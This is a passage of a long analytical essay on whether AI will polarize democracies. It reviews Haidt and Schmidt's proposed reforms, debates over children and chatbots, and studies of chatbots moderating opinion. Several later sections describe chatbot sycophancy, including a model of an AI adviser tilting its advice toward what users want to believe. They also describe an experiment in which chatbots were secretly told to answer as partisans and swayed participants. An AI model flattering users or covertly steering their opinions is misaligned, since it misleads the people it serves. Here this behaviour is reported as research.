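Surveys of trust cannot settle the matter. In Gallup's yearly poll, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio fell from 40 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2022 and 28 percent in 2025. ChatGPT appeared shortly after the 2022 poll, so half of the fall came before it. The later half could reflect AI, or the earlier decline could have continued for the same reasons. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare people or countries that saw many fakes with similar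 ones that saw few. *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay's full review, adds that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce trust. If it does, researchers would also need to account for the effect of essays like Haidt and Schmidt's.

Haidt and Schmidt's best reply is that trust wears away slowly, so no single election would show it. NPR (2024) provides some support, quoting an observer who saw a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" that year, in which people "just started to give up." The reply is plausible and fits Haidt's view that social media's effects took years to build up. But it means giving up the 18-month deadline, and without a new date or a measure that could prove it wrong, the prediction is much harder to test than the one they published.

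### The five reforms

Haidt and Schmidt wanted governments and platforms to authenticate users, mark AI-generated content, open up platform data, make platforms liable for some of their choices, and raise the minimum age for social media to 16. Most of these reforms were meant to help people trust what they encounter online.

Ravi Iyer, a longtime collaborator of Haidt's who spent more than four years at Meta, had advised on the essay. He accepted the four threats but thought the reforms fell short, and he went through them one at a time in *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*. Haidt published the critique on his own newsletter and said he should have used more of Iyer's advice in the essay.

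**Authenticating users.** Haidt and Schmidt argued that people behave better when they have a reputation to lose. Uber passengers do not know a driver's last name, but the company does and can punish bad conduct. Under their proposal, platforms would verify the person behind each account and label bots, but users could still post under a pseudonym. Iyer replied that drivers behave well because they value their ratings, not because Uber could trace them. Plenty of people are abusive online under their own names. He preferred to make accounts earn wide distribution by gaining the community's trust, as Reddit partly does with its votes.

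The more serious objections concern privacy and free speech. Iyer noted that anonymity protects political discussion in authoritarian countries, and a reader of Haidt's post said that authentication would expose whistleblowers. Pseudonyms only partly solve this, because someone still holds the list that connects them to real people, and a government could demand it. That is a problem for a plan meant partly to resist authoritarian states. But AI makes it easy to run thousands of fake accounts that vote for each other, so Iyer's system might also need some proof that its voters are human. Since 2023, platforms and AI companies have increasingly checked users' ages, which is a narrower measure than either proposal.

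**Marking AI content.** Viewers don't feel deceived by an edited photo if a label explains the edit, as when an estate agent adds furniture to an empty room. Haidt and Schmidt therefore wanted mandatory watermarks, along with a ban on sexual or violent deepfakes of identifiable people even when labeled. Iyer pointed out that people who want to deceive will not label their work. He wanted cameras and editing software to register genuine content from the start, so viewers could check where a picture came from.

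Labeling has become law in many places. China has required labels since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act includes a requirement to mark synthetic media in machine-readable form. In the United States, a 2025 federal law makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of someone without their consent. No federal law specifically covers AI in political ads, according to Solender, but four states prohibit some deceptive uses and 27 more require disclosure. The R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* recounts that a federal judge put one California law on hold over free speech concerns.

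Early results support Iyer. More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos in the 2026 cycle carried no disclosure, according to a report cited in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). A researcher told NPR that voters seldom notice the labels anyway (Jackson, 2026). Software is not yet a good substitute for labels. When Ahmed and colleagues tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-generated media, even their own. In their essay, Haidt and Schmidt compared fake video to an optical illusion that stays convincing after someone explains it, which is another reason to doubt that labels would help much.

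**Opening platform data.** Nobody outside Instagram knows what teenagers as a group see there, and Haidt and Schmidt thought companies would behave better if researchers could look. Iyer specifically wanted access to the companies' experiments, which show the effects of design changes. Leaked Facebook experiments had already shown that ranking health posts by engagement spread more misinformation. He argued that this access would be especially useful for AI, because reading a model's code reveals little about how it will behave. Europe has moved furthest. Since October 2025, approved researchers there have been able to request internal data from large platforms, but this still falls short of the routine access to experiments that Iyer wanted.

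**Liability.** American law has largely shielded websites from lawsuits over users' posts since 1996. Haidt and Schmidt accepted the principle but argued that a company which boosts some posts to sell advertising is no longer a passive bulletin board. Borrowing an analogy from the Center for Humane Technology, Iyer suggested something like building codes, which hold a builder responsible for using flammable materials but not for every fire.

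The Supreme Court decided two cases on the subject later that month and left the protection intact. But in late March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices aimed at children, and days later a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had addicted a young girl, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026). That summer Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with US states that included changes to its platforms. These outcomes are closer to Iyer's building codes than to liability for individual posts. However, they all concern children, and none makes a company pay for polarizing adults.

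Haidt and Schmidt proposed a **minimum age of 16**. A 1998 law had set the effective age at 13, after lobbying brought it down from a proposed 16, and made companies responsible only if they actually knew a user was younger. Haidt and Schmidt said 13 was too young because the worst damage seemed to come in early puberty. Iyer suggested no changes to the proposal. He thought a higher age would give parents back some control and ease the pressure to join, because fewer classmates would be using social media.

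Governments have made the most progress on this reform. Australia's ban for under-16s took effect in December 2025, France and Malaysia have passed their own, and Canada and the United States were considering similar measures by April 2026. Ava Smithing, a critic who debated Haidt that month, thinks companies should have to change their business models instead of just excluding children. Her objection is strong for anyone who starts from Haidt and Schmidt's argument about democracy, because a ban doesn't change the feed that people see when they join at 16.

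### Haidt on AI and children

Haidt has since applied the case for age limits to chatbots. In late 2025 he published *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions* on After Babel, telling parents to avoid both companions and AI toys. He argues that engagement is still the business model and that even the developers cannot explain why chatbots behave as they do. He treats technologies that radically alter childhood as harmful until they are shown to be safe. He admits that the research is sparse and that some short studies found benefits, including less loneliness. But he notes that those studies usually compared chatbots with being alone or watching videos, not with human company.

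Haidt's concerns have also widened. In a March 2026 lecture, reported in MIT's *Personal tech, social media, and the “decline of humanity”* (2026), he said that the destruction of people's ability to pay attention was a bigger problem than anxiety and depression. He expected AI to speed up the decline and recommended "a generally negative view" of both social media and AI. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he explained that children need to do hard things thousands of times, while AI can read the book and write the paper for them. In an October 2026 interview for Brookings' *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026), he described AI as the largest disrupter of childhood so far. The worry about shortcuts does not depend on engagement, because it would apply even to a chatbot that finished a child's homework in ten seconds and then switched off.

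Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, thinks lawmakers are wrong to regulate chatbots like social media. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, she counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, many of which reuse age checks, content restrictions and bans designed for social media. She considers these measures ineffective even for social media, and thinks that for chatbots they would cut children off from useful tools and make adults hand over personal information to prove their age. She would rather have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, so that apps could recognize a young user without collecting identity documents. She also wants better parental controls and specific rules for conversations about suicide.

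Ambrose and Haidt disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Ambrose wants rules to follow documented harms, but Haidt thinks the evidence will come too late, as he believes it did with social media. Her argument is stronger against a ban on all chatbots for minors than against Haidt's advice to parents. A ban would take away tutoring chatbots as well as companion chatbots, while parents can refuse to buy a talking toy without anyone checking an adult's identity.

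Companies have adopted some safeguards themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced teen accounts that rule out romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user, as ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026) reports. This was about four years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas Meta introduced teen accounts on Instagram twelve years after buying it. OpenAI's restrictions target the artificial friendship that Haidt fears but still allow homework help, much as Ambrose would want. OpenAI still has to know which users are teenagers, however, and Ambrose's device setting would identify them only if a parent had remembered to switch it on.

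## The opposing case that chatbots reduce polarization

Haidt and Schmidt wrote mainly about AI that fills people's feeds. In early 2026, several writers focused instead on people who ask chatbots questions. They broadly accept that social media increased polarization, but argue that this use of AI could reverse some of it.

### Converging and diverging media

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, calls a communication technology diverging if it drives people's pictures of reality apart and converging if it brings them closer together. The printing press was a diverging technology. It let Lutherans spread their ideas more widely than earlier heretics had, and it let scholars compare many texts and find contradictions between them. Network television in the United States was a converging one. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of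 three newscasts. With so few competitors, none gained much by being different, and all three relied on officials and other established sources.

Matthews doesn't present that period as ideal. In 1961 CBS fired a correspondent for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation. Eric Levitz makes a similar case for AI in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) and adds that the same broad agreement helped the American government wage a war based on lies.

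Matthews groups chatbots with network television because chatbots give everyone roughly the same answers until a user adds context. His main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which X users can bring into an argument. In January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. When the investor Paul Graham commented on the killing, many of Musk's admirers attacked him, and users in the replies asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not and that the shooting was unjustified. According to Matthews, other companies' models give similar answers because they learn from much the same text.

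Chatbots agree less on disputed claims in general than this example suggests. The economist Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, cites a 2026 study by Renault and colleagues of 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity. When both rated the same post, they agreed 53 percent of the time, and in 14 percent of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 64 percent of the time. Still, reading the chatbots' verdicts changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do.

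### Williams on the return of experts

Dan Williams argued in 2025 that social media's main political effect was to remove gatekeepers. In a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, he argues that chatbots give experts back some of their influence. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to that essay.

One of Williams's reasons is commercial. Roper quotes him in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* as saying that AI companies hope to get rich by putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". Partisan or false answers make that product worse and expose the company to lawsuits and bad publicity. His other reason is that a chatbot can go through the evidence on vaccines and autism with a single doubter, respond to that person's particular suspicions and never lose patience, whereas human experts often come across as condescending,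 and people who feel looked down on tend to stop listening.

Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and bases it mostly on his own use of chatbots, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher Explained How LLMs Could Undo the Damage*. Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media* reports that he expects only a marginal effect and thinks an immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism. This follows from his account of social media, because if people held populist views before they joined Facebook, they will keep most of them when they start using ChatGPT.

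Williams also concedes that experts are often wrong. A century ago the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed "intelligence bureaus" in which experts would assemble the facts for everyone else. As Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus* explains, Williams thinks chatbots are a commercial version of that idea and share its weakness. If most people consult the same few systems, fewer of them will be able to notice the experts' mistakes.

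### Burn-Murdoch's test

Later that March, John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect for the Financial Times in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* describes the method. Each chatbot discussed 61 topics several times with users simulated by language models. Half the users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. Burn-Murdoch matched these personas to chatbots using YouGov data on which party's supporters use which product.

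Grok drew conversations toward the center-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek drew them toward the center-left, all by similar amounts. Most people would therefore move slightly right on Grok and slightly left on the others, while hardliners on both sides would move toward the middle. Burn-Murdoch also checked for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, and found that hardliners still moved toward the middle on average when the chatbot knew their politics. He also found that people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe in rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, whereas the chatbots almost never endorsed either.

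According to a critique in UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch calculated how far users moved by taking a weighted average of their starting opinion (80 percent) and the chatbot's answer (20 percent). If opinions run from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right, and Grok's answer to a question is 3, a hard-line conservative who starts at 9 ends at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. A hard-line progressive who starts at −9 ends at −6.6. The gap between them shrinks from 18 points to 14.4.

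The gap between the two users would shrink by the same fifth wherever Grok's answer lay, as long as both got the same answer. Even if Grok flattered them, answering at 7 for the conservative and −5 for the progressive, the gap would fall to 16.8. The formula brings users closer together unless a chatbot's answers are as far apart as the users are. Burn-Murdoch's finding is therefore about where chatbots' answers lie and how little they vary with the person asking. That is useful evidence against the stronger claims about sycophancy, but it cannot show that anyone changes their mind, because the study had no human participants. UnHerd points out that the persuasion research he cited for the 20 percent tested chatbots told to persuade people, which an ordinary chatbot answering a question is not trying to do.

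By the same calculation, moderates can move away from the center. A mild conservative at 1 who asks Grok moves to 1.4, and a mild progressive at −1 whose preferred chatbot answers at −3 moves to −1.4. If people choose chatbots by party, the extremes could move closer together while moderates, who are much more numerous, move further apart.

The case also depends on what counts as extreme. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the left-wing blog From Arse to Elbow, reports an exchange which revealed that the survey data accentuated differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the apparent movement away from the extremes is movement away from one party's mainstream.

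### Experiments with real people

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 American adults. Participants rated their views on gun regulation, the budget deficit, energy policy and the war in Ukraine, then wrote a few sentences on whichever issue they felt most extreme about. Most then exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot that argued against them. For some participants the chatbot was blunt, and for others it acknowledged their points and asked questions. A control group talked with a chatbot about firefighters.

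People who argued with the blunt chatbot held views 0.28 standard deviations less extreme than the control group, which chatted about firefighters. For those who argued with the good listener, the difference was 0.27. The chatbot's manner did affect how participants felt about people on the other side. The good listener made them warmer toward those people than the control chat did, by 0.23 or 0.31 standard deviations depending on the measure. The blunt chatbot left them colder than the control chat did on one of the two measures. A polite chatbot that asked no questions made them no warmer than the control chat did.

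These effects look large compared with the 0.03 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found from six months of reordered feeds, but Hruschka and Appel measured theirs immediately after a single conversation. The groups in their first experiment also did not differ significantly in how extreme their views were, so the finding on extremity depends heavily on the second experiment.

There is some evidence that such effects last. An early version of *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports reductions in polarization that persisted after a month in two trials, with 811 and 838 Americans. The chatbot did about as well as paid human persuaders and a fixed text, although it did better on some measures of how people felt about the other side. Most of the benefit may come from simply hearing a good counterargument, in which case the chatbot's advantage is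 that it can supply one cheaply to anyone who asks.

The psychologists Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, accept that chatbots can shift partisan attitudes by acting like good listeners. But they object that researchers told the chatbots in these experiments to challenge people, and that a company trying to keep its users happy would do the reverse. None of the experiments resolves this objection, because people rarely open a chatbot to have their views on guns challenged.

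### Flattery, error and ownership

Matthews also says that sycophancy is his biggest doubt. He suspects that the severe cases, in which a chatbot supports a user's delusions, affect a minority of users and happen after very long conversations, but he admits that he doesn't know.

Milder flattery could polarize people too. In a mathematical model from Egorov and Sonin's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), an AI adviser has an incentive to tilt its advice toward what each person would like to believe. People who notice the tilt give the advice less weight, but they also learn less from it. Others mistake the flattery for information, and their politics begin to distort their factual beliefs. The distortion does the most damage when what someone wants to believe differs from what they currently believe. For example, a voter who favors tax cuts but has a sound suspicion that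 they don't pay for themselves could be talked out of it.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, surveyed more than 2,000 people in 70 countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports that the survey found conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social media to make people doubt their beliefs. The newsletter treats this as a sign of sycophancy, and it may be one. However, doubt is only useful when the belief is wrong, and Haidt and Schmidt feared that social media would make people doubt things that are true. The survey results don't distinguish doubt about false beliefs from doubt about true ones. The survey also found that 77 percent of respondents wanted AI to offer other viewpoints and corrections more often, though people do not always use the products they say they want.

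Chatbots also have to be accurate if they are to replace experts. In the study that Smith cites, the version of Grok on X did worse than human fact-checkers, but the version available to developers agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. How much the shortfall matters depends on what people would otherwise use. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes British trials in which people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, estimates that 13 percent of eligible voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. If those people would otherwise have searched the web, they gained little by switching, so the optimistic case depends on chatbots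 taking time away from social media feeds.

Convergence would also give power to whoever controls the chatbot. Matthews is reassured that Grok does not share Musk's politics, but Burn-Murdoch found it to the right of its competitors, so an owner may have some influence. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Grok was the only mainstream chatbot to have shifted much with the politics of Washington, and that openly partisan chatbots had begun to appear on conservative social media sites. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly instructed chatbots to answer as partisans. Conversations with them significantly influenced participants' opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage. Few participants would have had firm views on these subjects beforehand, so an owner who wanted to shift opinion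 quietly would do best to start with them.

### Feeds, answers and advertising

Haidt and Schmidt's prediction conflicts less with the opposing case than it appears to, because the two concern different uses of AI. A campaign can flood Facebook with fake videos while voters ask ChatGPT whether the videos are real, and both predictions would be partly right. Which effect is larger depends on how many people ask. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits and that most people will continue to follow little political news. People who never check claims now may not start just because checking has become easier.

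The main disagreement is about how companies will make money from chatbots that people return to every day. Williams expects companies to profit from accuracy, while Brady and Finkel expect advertising to push them toward engagement, as it did Facebook. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and by February hundreds of millions of people on the free version could see them. Within six weeks the ads were earning money at a rate of more than $100 million a year, from over 600 advertisers. Google had told advertisers it planned to bring ads to Gemini during 2026, and Meta was already using conversations with its assistant to target ads on its other platforms.

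That early revenue came to well under a dollar a year per user, which gives a company little reason to redesign its product. But both accounts of the incentives could be correct, each for different customers. Businesses and subscribers pay for good answers, while advertisers pay to reach everyone else, including most of the people whose political views are at issue.

Advertising does not always polarize. Brady and Finkel themselves point out that broadcast television depended on it, and the three networks are Matthews's best example of a converging medium. The networks needed one program to suit nearly everybody, so they had good reason to avoid offending half the audience. A chatbot can give each user a different answer, as a feed can show each user different posts, so its owner does not have that reason to avoid giving offense.

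OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that ads could influence the answers without advertisers changing any of them. This would happen if designers kept whichever changes made people talk longer, and people talked longer with a chatbot that agreed with them. Outside researchers can test how often a chatbot disagrees with its users, but they would need the company's data to find out whether disagreement drives users away.
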